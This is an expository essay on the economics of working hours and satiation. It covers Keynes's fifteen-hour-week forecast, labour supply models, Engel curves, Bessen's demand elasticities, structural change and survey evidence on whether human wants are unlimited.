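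Crafts argues that Keynes's prediction was much more accurate if we count hours over a lifetime. A British man of 20 could expect under five years of retirement in 1931 and more than sixteen in 2011. Crafts multiplied the expected years of work by annual hours and subtracted the result from expected waking hours. The remainder, which includes both leisure and work at home, rose 58 percent, from about 169,000 hours to 268,000.

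He then constructed the lifetime forecast Keynes might have made, assuming a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65, and the life expectancy that demographers of the 1930s predicted. The forecast increase was 53 percent, less than the actual gain. But leisure alone rose less than forecast, by about 42 percent rather than 56 percent, because men now do far more work at home.

Most of the 58 percent, however, comes from men living longer. Crafts's figures imply that if men had adopted the hours and retirement habits of 2011 but died at the ages of 1931, their lifetime free hours would have risen by only about 20 percent. The pattern is stronger in the American estimates. Ramey and Francis find that someone born in 2000 can expect almost 50 percent more lifetime leisure than someone born in 1890, but the share of life spent on leisure rises only from 24 to 26 percent. Longer life is a great benefit,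 and partly a result of technology, but living longer isn't a choice to take free time instead of goods.

### How a higher wage affects hours

Suppose a gardener's hourly pay doubles. An afternoon off now costs her twice as much in lost earnings, which gives her a reason to work more (the substitution effect). But she can also better afford an afternoon off, which gives her a reason to work less (the income effect). Keynes assumed that the income effect would be much stronger.

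A simple model shows how easily it would have to win. Suppose the gardener spends everything she earns, so her consumption *c* equals her hourly wage *w* times her hours *h*. She chooses her hours to make this as large as possible:

c^(1−g)/(1−g) − h^(1+f)/(1+f)

The first term is her satisfaction from goods and the second is the burden of work. The number *g* sets how fast the marginal utility of consumption falls, and *f* sets how fast each extra hour of work becomes harder to bear. (When *g* is exactly 1, the logarithm of *c* replaces the first term.) One more hour earns her *w*, each unit of which is worth c^(−g) to her, and costs her h^f in effort. She stops when the gain equals the cost:

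w × c^(−g) = h^f

Replacing *c* with *wh* and collecting the terms in *h* gives her hours:

h = w^((1−g)/(g+f))

If *g* is less than 1, she works more as her wage rises. If it equals 1, the two effects cancel and her hours stay the same. If it is greater than 1, the income effect is stronger and her hours fall. The next table shows how she responds to an eightfold wage rise, starting from 48 hours a week, when *f* is 2.

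| g | Weekly hours | Consumption, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 48 | 8.0 |
| 1.75 | 32 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 29 | 4.8 |
| 4.8 | 15 | 2.5 |

With *g* at 2, she cuts her hours by about 40 percent but still works far more than fifteen a week. She would cut them to fifteen if *g* were about 4.8, which means that doubling her consumption would reduce the value to her of an extra unit to about one twenty-eighth of what it was. She would then have only two and a half times as many goods as before, whereas Keynes expected people to live four to eight times as well. To consume eight times as much on fifteen hours a week, she would need nearly 26 times her original wage.

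In the data, hours seem to respond much less to wages. Huberman and Minns studied about 21,000 records of wages and hours from 1870 to 1900, most of them American, and found that a 10 percent higher wage went with a working week about 1 percent shorter. At that rate, multiplying the wage by eight would cut a 48-hour week to 39 hours, close to what full-time workers worked in 2000.

Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, reach a similar conclusion from a longer record. In 25 countries between 1870 and 1998, hours of work per head fell by a little under half a percent a year, though some of the earliest figures are extrapolations. They prove that people with unchanging tastes could behave this way while wages and consumption grew steadily, and they identify the utility functions that allow it. The gardener's utility function is one of them if *g* is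 above 1. If output per hour grows by 2 percent a year and hours fall by 0.4 percent, her *g* is 1.75 when *f* is 2. At that rate, weekly hours would fall from 48 in 1930 to 15 in about 2220.

Boppart and Krusell treat the postwar United States as an exception, because hours per head have hardly fallen there. Hours per worker kept falling, but many more women took jobs. Ramey and Francis instead think the income and substitution effects roughly cancelled in the United States, since leisure grew so little while wages grew so much. That would put *g* close to 1.

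A steady long-run trend also doesn't prove that rising wages caused it. Average annual hours in Huberman and Minns's fourteen countries fell by 19 percent between 1913 and 1929, whereas a decline of 0.4 percent a year would have reduced them by about 6 percent. Those years included the campaign for an eight-hour day, and many workers had recently gained the vote or joined unions. Higher incomes may have made shorter hours affordable, but politics seems to have affected when workers got them.

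### Why hours did not fall further

One explanation is that inventors kept creating new things to buy. A clerk in 1930 with eight times his salary could have bought more coal, more suits and a bigger house, and might soon have preferred time off. His grandson could also buy air travel, a television and central heating. In the model, new goods slow the fall in the marginal utility of consumption, which lowers *g*. Crafts lists this among the standard explanations but doesn't estimate its size, which would be hard to do without knowing how people would have behaved if nobody had invented anything.

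Crafts adds that people work longer now to pay for retirement later. Men's life expectancy at 65 rose from 11.4 years in 1931 to 18.3 in 2011, so a man retiring at that age needs about 1.6 times as much saved to support the same spending. This helps explain why the working week stayed long, although Crafts doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

#### Inequality and emulation

Bowles and Park (2005), in *Emulation, Inequality, and Work Hours*, tested Thorsten Veblen's idea that people work to keep up with the spending of the rich. They used annual data from ten countries between 1963 and 1998 and measured inequality by how far earnings at the ninetieth percentile exceeded the median. They compared each country with itself over time, allowing for changes in wages, national income, unemployment, union membership and women's employment. An increase of one standard deviation in inequality was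 associated with 3.4 percent more work hours, or about 60 hours in an 1,800-hour year. Taken literally, their estimate means that inequality accounted for 59 percent of the gap between American and Swedish hours in 1992.

Linda Bell and Richard Freeman offer another reason for the same pattern. Working long hours can win a promotion, and a promotion is worth more where pay is more unequal. Bowles and Park replied by measuring pay differences between industries, which shouldn't affect anyone's chance of promotion within a firm. These differences still predicted hours. But Bowles and Park could not find a source of variation in inequality that was plausibly unrelated to hours. When they split their period at 1983, the estimates became smaller and only marginally significant.

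Older evidence is mixed as well. Huberman and Minns found that between 1870 and 1900, greater inequality went with longer hours in the United States and Canada, but with shorter hours in Britain, Belgium, Denmark and Italy. CORE Econ's *Doing the best you can* plots the income share of the top 1 percent against annual hours in ten countries over the twentieth century, and hours are generally longer when that share is higher. But both fell over much of the century, so the plot may partly reflect a shared trend. If inequality lengthens hours, its decline in the decades after 1930 should have brought hours closer to Keynes's forecast. The change in inequality over those decades cannot explain why hours remained long, though emulation still could.

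A later model by Oh, Park and Bowles adds employers to the account. In it, the firm sets the hours, and the most profitable working week may be longer than its employees want, even if they are trying to keep up with the rich. Workers then need unions or laws to shorten it.

#### Taxes and institutions

Edward Prescott, a Nobel laureate in economics, blamed taxes for the difference between Europe and the United States. The gardener's case shows when he could be right. Suppose a government raises the tax on each extra pound she earns from 40 percent to 60 percent. If it spends the money on things that are no use to her, she is poorer, and with *g* and *f* both at 2 she works about 11 percent more. If it returns the money as benefits or services worth as much to her as cash, she keeps less from each extra hour without becoming poorer, and she works about 10 percent less, which is a little under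 half the gap between German and American hours in 2000.

Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote instead credited mainly European unions and labour regulation. Huberman and Minns think both accounts start too late. In 1900, long before modern tax rates, Germans already had 18 days off a year and Americans only five. Huberman and Minns calculate that the difference in days off explains 45 percent of the German-American gap in 2000. They suggest that workers in North America and Australia lived closer to their jobs and so found it easier to go in every day, but they call this speculation, and fourteen countries are too few to settle it. Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, disputes their methods and uses New Zealand's history to challenge their scepticism about government policy.

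These accounts explain differences between countries better than they explain Keynes's error. Germany has high taxes, strong unions and long holidays, but Germans still work far more than 780 hours a year.

#### The appeal of work and of leisure

Some people may keep working because they like it. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, argues that work has psychological value and that nobody needs unlimited leisure. In a 1985 American survey that Ramey and Francis use, people rated their enjoyment of their jobs at 7 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.8 for television, 5.8 for housework and 4.8 for laundry. Ramey and Francis suspect that office workers today enjoy their jobs more than factory workers did in 1900, which would give them less reason to cut their hours. But an average score is weak evidence of how much people enjoy the fortieth hour of the week, and the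 survey doesn't show how many hours they would work without pay.

Leisure has also become more attractive, which makes the missed forecast harder to explain. In *Cheap Thrills*, Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) fitted a model to data from OECD countries and concluded that falling recreation prices explain a large fraction of the decline in working hours. Econlife's *Work Leisure Balance* (2023) reports that these falling prices account for a third of the increase in leisure, and that televisions have become a thousand times cheaper since 1950.

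Better entertainment, like cheaper entertainment, can lead people to work less. According to *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, younger American men spent 2.7 hours a week more on recreational computing in 2014–17 than in 2004–07, an increase of 60 percent. Their extra free time alone would have raised this by only 22 percent, or about one hour. The rest of the increase suggests that games and other computer entertainment had improved. If cheaper and better entertainment caused part of the fall in working hours, higher wages caused less of it than Boppart and Krusell's account implies.

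### What shorter hours imply about wants

Falling hours do not show that people are running out of wants. The gardener always gains something from an extra unit of consumption, whatever the value of *g*, yet her hours fall whenever *g* is above 1.

The average person was evidently nowhere near a ceiling on what she wanted to buy. A worker at that ceiling would have no use for more money, so each time her wage doubled she would halve her hours and spend the same as before. But Huberman and Minns's estimate implies that doubling the wage shortens the week by only about 7 percent. By Crafts's figures, consumer spending per head in Britain was 4.7 times as high in 2011 as in 1931.

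Long working hours are weak evidence that wants have no limit, because people may work them to save for old age, satisfy an employer or enjoy the company of coworkers. The decline in working hours since 1870 is evidence against the belief that people will always choose more goods over more free time.

In Britain, highly educated men increased their paid work from 320 minutes a day in 1974 to 332 in 2014, while men with less education cut theirs from 356 to 318. Crafts notes that the best educated men had been the leisure class early in the twentieth century. Heilbroner would have expected the people with the most money to be the first to lose interest in earning more, a change that overall averages could hide. The longer hours of highly educated men are evidence against this, although education is only a rough guide to income and some of these men surely enjoy their jobs.

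## Do people get enough of particular goods?

We can't tell from total income and working hours whether people have had enough of any particular good. They might reach a limit on food, then cloth, then cars, and still spend more every year. Heilbroner's limit on wants as a whole would be easier to believe in if people had already reached limits on particular goods.

Economists look for such limits with Engel curves, which show how much people spend on a good at each level of income while prices stay the same. They are named after Ernst Engel, a German statistician who reported in an 1857 study of Saxony that poorer families spent a larger share of their budgets on food. The general pattern, that the share of spending on food falls as income rises, is called Engel's law.

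Suppose a family earning £400 a week spends £200 on food. Its income then doubles, and it spends £280 on food. Food has fallen from 50 to 35 percent of the budget, although the family spends 40 percent more on it. The income elasticity of a good is the percentage change in spending on it when income rises by one percent. For this family's food, it is about 0.5. Economists call a good a necessity if its income elasticity is below one and a luxury if it is above one.

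Satiation would mean an income elasticity of zero. The family in the example has an elasticity well above zero, yet its spending still follows Engel's law, so a falling budget share alone doesn't show that people have had enough.

### Food and farming

American households spent more than 20 percent of their budgets on food in the 1950s and spend less than 10 percent now, while average income has more than tripled. If the share halved while income tripled, real spending on food per person rose by half, which implies an income elasticity of about 0.4. (This is only a rough figure, because the price of food relative to other things changed too.)

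The effect on farm work was much larger. The economist Imas writes in *What will be scarce?* that about 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now. The workforce is about six times as large as it was in 1900, so the number of farm workers has fallen by at least 70 percent.

Limited appetite explains only part of the fall in farm jobs. In a hypothetical country of 100 households that neither imports nor exports food, 40 households farm in 1900, so each feeds two and a half. Better seed, machinery and fertiliser then let each farming household feed 50, so two are enough. If every household wanted 50% more food, the country would need three. It would need all 40 only if everyone consumed twenty times as much as before. Farm jobs disappeared because productivity rose far more than demand for food, and that would have happened even if people had never become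 completely full.

Spending on food can keep rising long after people have enough to eat, because richer people buy better cuts, fruit out of season and meals that someone else has cooked. Statisticians often count restaurant meals as a service, so the falling share of spending recorded as food exaggerates how far people have lost interest in spending on eating.

### Cloth, steel and cars

Manufactured goods are a harder test than food, because the size of the stomach doesn't limit how many shirts a person can own. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, a study of the American textile, steel and car industries, Bessen (2019) reports that makers of woven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Steelmakers went from over 500,000 to 100,000. Bessen focuses mainly on earlier decades, when productivity rose fast in all three industries and employment rose too.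 During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles grew nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold, so the industry needed over three times as much labour.

His explanation depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage increase in the quantity people buy when the price falls by one percent. Suppose competition keeps the price of cloth equal to its labour cost. If a better loom raises output per hour by one percent, the price falls by one percent, and employment grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below. With an elasticity of 2, people buy two percent more cloth, but each yard takes one percent less work, so employment rises by about one percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only half a percent more, so employment falls by about half a percent.

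The next table follows an imaginary mill through three doublings of productivity, while wages stay the same and demand becomes less elastic.

| | Yards per worker | Price of a yard | Yards sold | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | $8 | 1,000 | 100 |
| First doubling, elasticity 2 | 20 | $4 | 4,000 | 200 |
| Second doubling, elasticity 0.5 | 40 | $2 | 5,657 | 141 |
| Third doubling, elasticity 0.1 | 80 | $1 | 6,063 | 76 |

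Customers buy more cloth at every stage. The mill nevertheless ends with fewer workers than it started with.

Bessen argues that demand becomes less elastic because people put a good to its most valuable uses first. He takes the idea from Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who observed in 1844 that when stone gets cheaper, people begin using it for jobs they used to do with brick or wood, and then for paving roads. Similarly, a first set of clothes is worth a great deal to its owner, but curtains are worth buying only when cloth is cheap. While cloth is expensive, most of its possible uses are not yet worth the price, so a price cut leads to many new purchases. Once cloth is cheap, few such uses remain, so a further cut adds few purchases.

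The simplest version of the model spreads all the possible uses of cloth evenly between those worth nothing and those worth some highest amount *b*. At a price *p*, people buy cloth for every use worth more than *p*. The elasticity of demand is then

*p* / (*b* − *p*)

which falls below one as soon as the price is less than half of *b*. At that price buyers have met exactly half of their possible uses for cloth. Employment in the industry therefore starts to fall while half the demand is still unmet, so a shrinking workforce is poor evidence that customers are satiated.

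Bessen's estimates of the elasticity itself are better evidence:

| | Early estimate | Late estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

With an elasticity of 0.02, halving the price of cotton cloth would raise purchases by about 1.4 percent, which is close to satiation in the ordinary sense.

Bessen describes the estimates as very rough. His curves fit the historical data closely, but smooth curves usually fit quantities that rose for decades and then levelled off. The model also leaves out close substitutes. A family that buys no more cotton when the price falls may have enough clothes, or it may prefer polyester. A low elasticity for steel may likewise partly reflect competition from aluminium and plastic. Imports also took some of the jobs, so employment fell below the model's predictions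 in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995.

Even so, the cotton figures count against the idea that goods are necessities or luxuries by nature. Cloth is a textbook necessity today, but Bessen points out that nineteenth-century Americans bought so much more of it as they grew richer that it must have been a luxury then. He thinks consumption grew mostly because cloth became cheaper. Real income per head in the United States rose thirtyfold between 1810 and 2011, but output per hour in cotton textiles rose over eight hundredfold and the real price of cloth fell to roughly a thousandth of its earlier level.

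### Income effects and price effects

Other economists give income the larger role. They study structural change, the long-run movement of spending and jobs from farming to manufacturing and then to services, and they have two main explanations for it. People may want proportionately more services as they get richer, or services may take a growing share of spending because their productivity rises slowly, which makes them more expensive relative to everything else (the cost disease).

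Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, tried to measure how much each explanation contributes. They used employment, prices and consumption in 39 countries since the Second World War, with an average of 42 years of data for each. The countries include Ghana, India, Taiwan and the United States. They sorted all economic activity into farming, manufacturing and services, and took manufacturing as the yardstick for the other two. For services, leaving out their adjustments for trade, the relation they estimated is:

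log (service jobs / manufacturing jobs) = (1 − *s*) × log (price of services / price of manufactures) + (1 − *s*) × (*e* − 1) × log (real consumption) + a constant for each country

The first term on the right is the price effect, where *s* measures how readily people switch to whichever kind of good has become cheaper. Comin and his co-authors put *s* at about 0.5, which means people don't switch much, so services take a larger share of spending and jobs when they become more expensive. The second term is the income effect. If *e* is above one, people shift towards services as they grow richer, even when prices do not change. The constant absorbs lasting differences between countries, so the estimates rest on changes within each country over time. The income effect shows up in years when incomes rose but relative prices barely moved, and the price effect in years when relative prices moved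 a lot.

An equation of the same form applies to farming, where *e* is about 0.1. If real consumption doubles and relative prices do not change, farm employment falls by roughly a quarter relative to manufacturing employment.

Comin and colleagues calculated how much of the predicted change within countries came from income and how much from prices. For farming relative to manufacturing, income accounted for 98 percent and prices for 2 percent. For services, income alone accounted for 84 percent and prices for 27 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because the two effects tended to move in opposite directions and partly cancelled out. Subtracting the 27 percent for prices from 100 gives a more cautious figure of 73 percent for income. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2015), an earlier version of the paper, which they revised in 2019, put income's share at over 75 percent. Imas and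 others still quote that figure.

These percentages are shares of what the model predicts, and it predicts the rise of services less well than the decline of farming. It captures 97 percent of the variation in farm employment relative to manufacturing, but only 57 percent for services, and part of that comes from fixed differences between countries. Timo Boppart, who studied American spending on goods and services with a different model, concluded that income and prices mattered about equally. His model makes demand for services less sensitive to price as the economy grows, which tends to give prices a bigger role. Income probably mattered most for the move out of farming, but for services the split between income and prices depends a good deal on the choice of model.

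The apparent conflict with Bessen is mostly a difference of scale. The price of cotton cloth fell a thousandfold, which can transform the market for cloth. But cloth is one item among thousands, and the average price of manufactures relative to food or services changed far less. Income and price effects are also harder to separate in practice than in an equation. Cheaper cloth leaves a family with money to spare, and Comin and his co-authors count that gain as income. Much of their income effect therefore comes from falling prices, as Imas notes.

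How close does this bring anyone to satiation? They also calculated income elasticities, for two countries at very different levels of income and, from a separate survey, for the average American household:

| | Food or farm goods | Manufactures | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania, 2000 | 0.57 | 1.15 | 1.29 |
| Netherlands, 2000 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| United States, 1999–2010 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 1.20 |

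Manufactured goods were a luxury in Tanzania and a necessity in the Netherlands, much as cotton was a luxury at one time in the United States and a necessity at another. Even the Dutch still wanted more farm goods as their incomes rose, with demand growing about half as fast as income.

The three economists split American households at the median income. Rising income seemed to shift spending towards services slightly less in the richer half, but the difference could have been due to chance. Estimates for much poorer households in India were similar. Across the range of incomes studied, people do not seem to lose their taste for services as they get richer.

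People who spend their whole income must have income elasticities that average one, once each good is weighted by its share of the budget. If the elasticity for food is below one, the elasticity for something else must be above one. The growing share of services is therefore partly arithmetic, and it would occur even if people cared only mildly about the extra services. The model can show where the money goes as people grow richer, but because it assumes non-satiation, it can't test whether they might one day stop wanting to spend.

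### What richer households buy

Where people spend their money matters for Leontief's question about who gets paid. In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, Hubmer (2018) matched American household spending from 1980 to 2015 with production records for about 400 industries. For each product, he calculated how much of the price ended up as wages, including wages at the suppliers of parts and materials. He found that richer households spent a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. Consistent with this, Imas reports that in 2022 the top fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and that the gap was wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

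If people move towards labour-intensive goods as they get richer, economic growth should raise the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work. But the American labour share was roughly steady until the early 1980s and has fallen since. Hubmer attributes this to firms replacing workers with equipment as it became cheaper relative to consumer goods, by about 3 percent a year before 1982 and about 6 percent a year afterwards. In his model, the two effects roughly cancelled out until the early 1980s, after which the effect of cheaper equipment was stronger.

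The first force did not help Leontief's horses, because Americans did not develop a taste for horse-drawn things as they grew richer. But Hubmer's evidence for this force comes from comparing rich and poor households in the same years, when the rich households have high incomes both in absolute terms and relative to other people. A surgeon hires a gardener partly because she has money and partly because gardeners earn much less than she does. If everybody's income rose tenfold, the gardener's would too, and the surgeon might buy a robotic mower instead. Hubmer's model allows for changes in relative prices, but it still has to assume that people with higher incomes in the future will have the tastes of people with higher incomes today.

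### New goods

Spending can also move to new products. Aoki and Yoshikawa (1999) built a theory of growth on this in *Demand Creation and Economic Growth*. In their model, growth slows because demand for existing products becomes saturated, not because each additional machine adds less to output than the last, as in standard theories. Sales of any one product grow fast at first and eventually stop growing, so the economy keeps expanding only if firms introduce new products.

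Yoshikawa and Ando (2015), in *Product Innovation and Economic Growth Part IV*, argue that the output of individual goods follows a logistic curve, in which the growth rate is proportional to the room left in the market. A product that starts out growing at nearly 10 percent a year grows at 5 percent when its market is half full and at 1 percent when it is nine-tenths full. They conclude that without new goods and services, growth in a rich country would eventually fall to zero.

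Almost nobody owned a car in 1900, but American households now spend roughly 15 percent of their budgets on buying, fuelling and maintaining cars. The share spent on all new goods depends on what one counts as new. A film streamed to a telephone could count as a new good or as a cheaper form of theatre. Cars themselves took over much of the work of horses, trams and trains, so part of that 15 percent pays for a want that people already had. Electric light likewise replaced candles. The share of spending on new goods will therefore always look larger than the share on new wants.

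Inventors seem to work on what people will spend money on, which may be why new goods have kept arriving. Jaravel (2017), in *Unequal gains from product innovations*, used shifts in the American income and age distributions to identify increases in demand that were unrelated to production costs. When demand for a type of product rose, firms introduced more new products of that type, and prices of the existing ones rose more slowly. Product variety also grew faster for richer households. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Luxuries into Necessities*, used barcode data linked to company accounts and found that firms with richer customers innovate more. As prices fall, these firms' luxuries spread to poorer households and become necessities, as cotton cloth did.

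This evidence provides a mechanism for the human ingenuity that Simon trusted. If families had money they didn't want to spend, they would be an excellent market for anyone who could think of something they wanted. But a product with a new barcode may be only a new flavour of yoghurt, so counts of new products are weak evidence that firms are discovering new wants.

### From each good to all goods

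If the list of goods never changed, satiation in each good would imply Heilbroner's ceiling. Someone with all the food, cloth, cars and concerts she could use would have reached a bliss point if nothing else were available. But if the list can grow, she may have enough of every good that existed in 1966 and still want a mobile phone. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay on automation and wages, makes a similar distinction. Any fixed set of ordinary consumer goods can provide only so much satisfaction, however large the quantities, but research that produces new goods can raise the limit.

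The record of new goods does not prove that they will always arrive fast enough to sustain growth. *A Model of Economic Growth with Saturating Demand* (Kunimune, 2011) shows how difficult that is. In this model, people want only a fixed maximum of each good, and firms start making a new one once demand for all the old ones is met. Suppose all goods are the same size and a new one arrives every ten years. When there are ten goods, the eleventh adds 10 percent to total demand over the decade, or about 1 percent a year. When there are a hundred, the next adds only about 0.1 percent a year. To keep growth at 1 percent, firms would then have to introduce a new good every year, and later several a year.

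Real economies are less rigid than this. Some new goods have much larger markets than others, and firms introduce new goods before demand for old ones is saturated. Bessen dates the great expansions in his three industries from particular inventions: the power loom in 1814, the Bessemer steel process in 1856 and Ford's assembly line in 1913. These inventions did not depend on people already having enough of something else. But if growth is to continue after demand for existing goods is saturated, the flow of new goods has to grow with the economy.

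Bessen also says that past predictions of technological unemployment failed to anticipate major new sources of demand. That is a good reason to distrust Heilbroner's argument, which rested on what he could imagine, but a weaker reason to trust Simon's. Nobody in 1966 could have listed the goods of 2026, and nobody today can list those of 2086, but we would be unable to list them whether there will be many or hardly any.

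## Are human wants unlimited?

New goods can keep an economy growing only if people go on wanting them. Introductory textbooks mostly state as fact that people will. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Paul Bain, a social psychologist at the University of Bath, quotes one by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors, who write that scarcity exists "because people have unlimited wants in a world of limited resources." Bain looked for evidence behind such statements and found that textbook writers offered either none or anecdotes, such as a car buyer who will soon want a better car. He and another psychologist, Renata Bongiorno, decided to ask people how much they wanted.

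### How much money people say they want

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people in 42 community samples from 33 countries to imagine an "absolutely ideal life", realistic or not, and to say how much money they would want in it. People might name a small sum because they don't want the work or risk of earning a large one, so the researchers made the money a matter of luck. Each person chose a prize in a hypothetical lottery where every prize had the same odds (Bain, 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*). The prizes increased tenfold at each step, from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the largest would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

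A person with unlimited wants has no reason to choose anything but the largest prize. Under a quarter of people chose it. The share ranged from 8 percent to 39 percent across countries. Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life* gives 8 percent for China and 32 percent for the United States. In 86 percent of countries most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. (The 86 percent probably refers to samples, since 36 out of 42 is 86 percent and no whole number of countries out of 33 is.)

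The people who wanted $100 billion tended to be young city-dwellers who valued power, success and independence. They were more common in countries where people accept inequality and put the group before the individual, although China fits that description and had very few of them. Gender, education, social class and a country's level of economic development made no meaningful difference. If wants grew in step with means, people in rich countries should have chosen larger prizes, but the method could easily miss a moderate difference. Each prize was ten times the one before, so people whose ideal sums were $3 million and $20 million might both have chosen $10 million.

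The obvious objection is that the choice was hypothetical, so people gave up no money by choosing a modest prize. They may also have been thinking about the drawbacks of a huge fortune. Haesevoets, Dierckx and Van Hiel (2022), in *Do people believe that you can have too much money?*, asked 1,504 people across five studies to imagine lottery jackpots of different sizes. People expected larger jackpots to make them happier up to a point and less happy beyond it. Someone who declines $100 billion may therefore want to avoid kidnappers and requests for money, and might still have uses for more than $10 million. A person could also take the $100 billion and give most of it away. People who chose $100 billion were more likely to say they would use it to help others, though they did not rank helping others any higher among their values.

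A more serious objection is that few of these people can have had $10 million, so they were guessing how they would feel with it. An essay on the themes of Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* cites a 2005 survey of wealthy Americans by PNC Advisors, a wealth manager. The median amount people said they needed was $2.4 million among those who had between half a million and a million dollars, $10.4 million among those who had at least $5 million, and $18.1 million among those who had at least $10 million. A wealth manager's survey is hardly neutral, and this one asked what people needed, not what they would have in an ideal life. Still, the richer respondents knew what it was like to have several million dollars, and they typically said they needed about twice as much.

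### What $10 million each would take

Invested at 3 percent above inflation, $10 million provides $300,000 a year indefinitely. That is about $33,000 in 1966 dollars, slightly more than the family income Simon forecast for 2006 and far less than the $112,000 that Heilbroner couldn't imagine a family spending. If people meant what they said, most people's wants have a limit, and it is lower than Heilbroner supposed.

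The limit is still far above what the world can provide. Household wealth worldwide is roughly $500 trillion, or about $60,000 for each of 8.3 billion people. Giving everyone $10 million would take about 166 times as much. If wealth per person grows by 2 percent a year, reaching that level would take 258 years (log 166 / log 1.02). The table repeats the calculation for other sums.

| Wealth per person | Multiple of today's average | Years at 2 percent growth |
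|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 17 | 142 |
| $10 million | 166 | 258 |
| $100 million | 1,660 | 374 |
| $100 billion for one person in five, $10 million for the rest | 332,000 | 642 |

Americans have an average wealth of around half a million dollars and would need about 150 years to reach an average of $10 million. The wealth estimate is rough, but an error of 20 percent would change that time by only about ten years.

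The last row shows how much a minority can affect total demand. Bain and Bongiorno found that most people do not have unlimited wants, which counts strongly against the textbook claim about human nature. But total demand depends on how much people want as well as how many want it. If a fifth of the population would take any sum available, it makes little difference to the total that everyone else would stop at $10 million.

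Bongiorno was more hopeful, suggesting that a wealth tax might be more popular than people suppose. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* (2022) adds that the richest person's $200 billion would give more than 200,000 people their ideal lives. That figure allows $1 million per person, and at $10 million each the money would be enough for 20,000 people.

These calculations also assume that $10 million would buy the same life no matter how many other people had it. A rich household today can hire a cook because the cook does not have $10 million. And much of the world's wealth is the market value of land and shares, which can rise without anyone producing more.

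### Do wants grow with possessions?

When Bain and Bongiorno published their results, economists told them they had overlooked the work of Richard Easterlin, an American economist who had studied what people wanted and what they owned over many years. In *Income and Happiness* (2001), Easterlin proposed that young adults start out with similar material wants whatever their prospects, so those with higher incomes can afford more of what they want and are happier. But as people's incomes rise with age, their material wants rise roughly in proportion, so they get no closer to having what they want. He compared this to ring toss, in which players who improve tend to stand farther from the peg.

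The evidence for similar starting points is good. In 1976, American high school seniors who planned to attend a four-year college and those who did not each rated an average of 4.5 out of twelve consumer goods as important. To see what happened later, Easterlin used national surveys from 1978 and 1994. Interviewers handed people a list and asked which items belonged to "the good life – the life you'd like to have," then which of them they already had. Ten of the items were expensive goods, including a home, a car, a second car, travel abroad and a swimming pool. The averages below follow each generation across the two surveys, which interviewed different individuals.

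| Age in 1978 and in 1994 | Goods owned | Goods wanted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29, then 30–44 | 1.7, then 3.1 | 4.4, then 5.6 | 2.7, then 2.5 |
| 30–44, then 45–59 | 2.5, then 3.2 | 4.3, then 5.4 | 1.8, then 2.2 |
| 45–59, then 60 and over | 3.0, then 3.2 | 4.4, then 5.0 | 1.4, then 1.8 |

On average people acquired 0.8 more goods and wanted 1.0 more. As they bought homes and cars, more of them began to want foreign travel, pools and vacation homes.

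But the table also allows another explanation, because something seems to have raised everyone's wants between the two surveys, whatever they had bought themselves. It may have been the country's growing wealth, advertising or a change in attitudes. In 1978 the oldest group owned nearly twice as many of the goods as the youngest, yet wanted no more of them. By 1994 every generation wanted more, including the oldest, who had acquired hardly any more of the goods. People aged 30 to 44 in 1994 wanted 5.6 goods, compared with 4.3 for people of that age in 1978. Easterlin acknowledged that his data might reflect such effects.

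He had some evidence that people's own incomes mattered too. Using education as a stand-in for income, he found that over the same years the better educated acquired more goods than the less educated, and their wants grew by 0.4 goods more. But when he compared wants with income itself, the correlation rose with age, as he had predicted, only from −0.01 to 0.08 in the younger generation and from 0.05 to 0.14 in the older one. Even a correlation of 0.14 means income accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in how many goods people want.

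Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed these surveys using the reported incomes of all 11,865 respondents over sixteen years. About a third had no unfulfilled wants on the list, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average. Bain says Easterlin's studies relied on selected age groups and years without a clear reason, and sometimes treated statistically insignificant results as findings.

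This refutes the claim that everyone always wants more of the listed goods. It is weaker evidence against Easterlin's theory, which also implies that richer people have fewer unmet wants at any given time, since everyone starts with similar aspirations and the rich can afford to satisfy more of them. His disputed claim is that people's wants grow as they get richer over the years, and comparing rich and poor people at one point in time doesn't show how anyone's wants change.

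Both sides also depend on a list of ten goods. Suppose a dentist wants six of them and owns all six. She has no unfulfilled wants by this measure, even if she is saving for a sailing boat and a new kitchen. Since people with high incomes are more likely to own what is on the list, their unmet wants will seem to shrink even if they now want other things. The list doesn't measure quality either, and a student and a surgeon who both want "a home you own" probably have different homes in mind. It is therefore biased towards finding that people have enough. Bain replies that economists accepted the same list when Easterlin used it to argue the opposite. That is a fair complaint about the economists, but the list still leaves out many things people might want.

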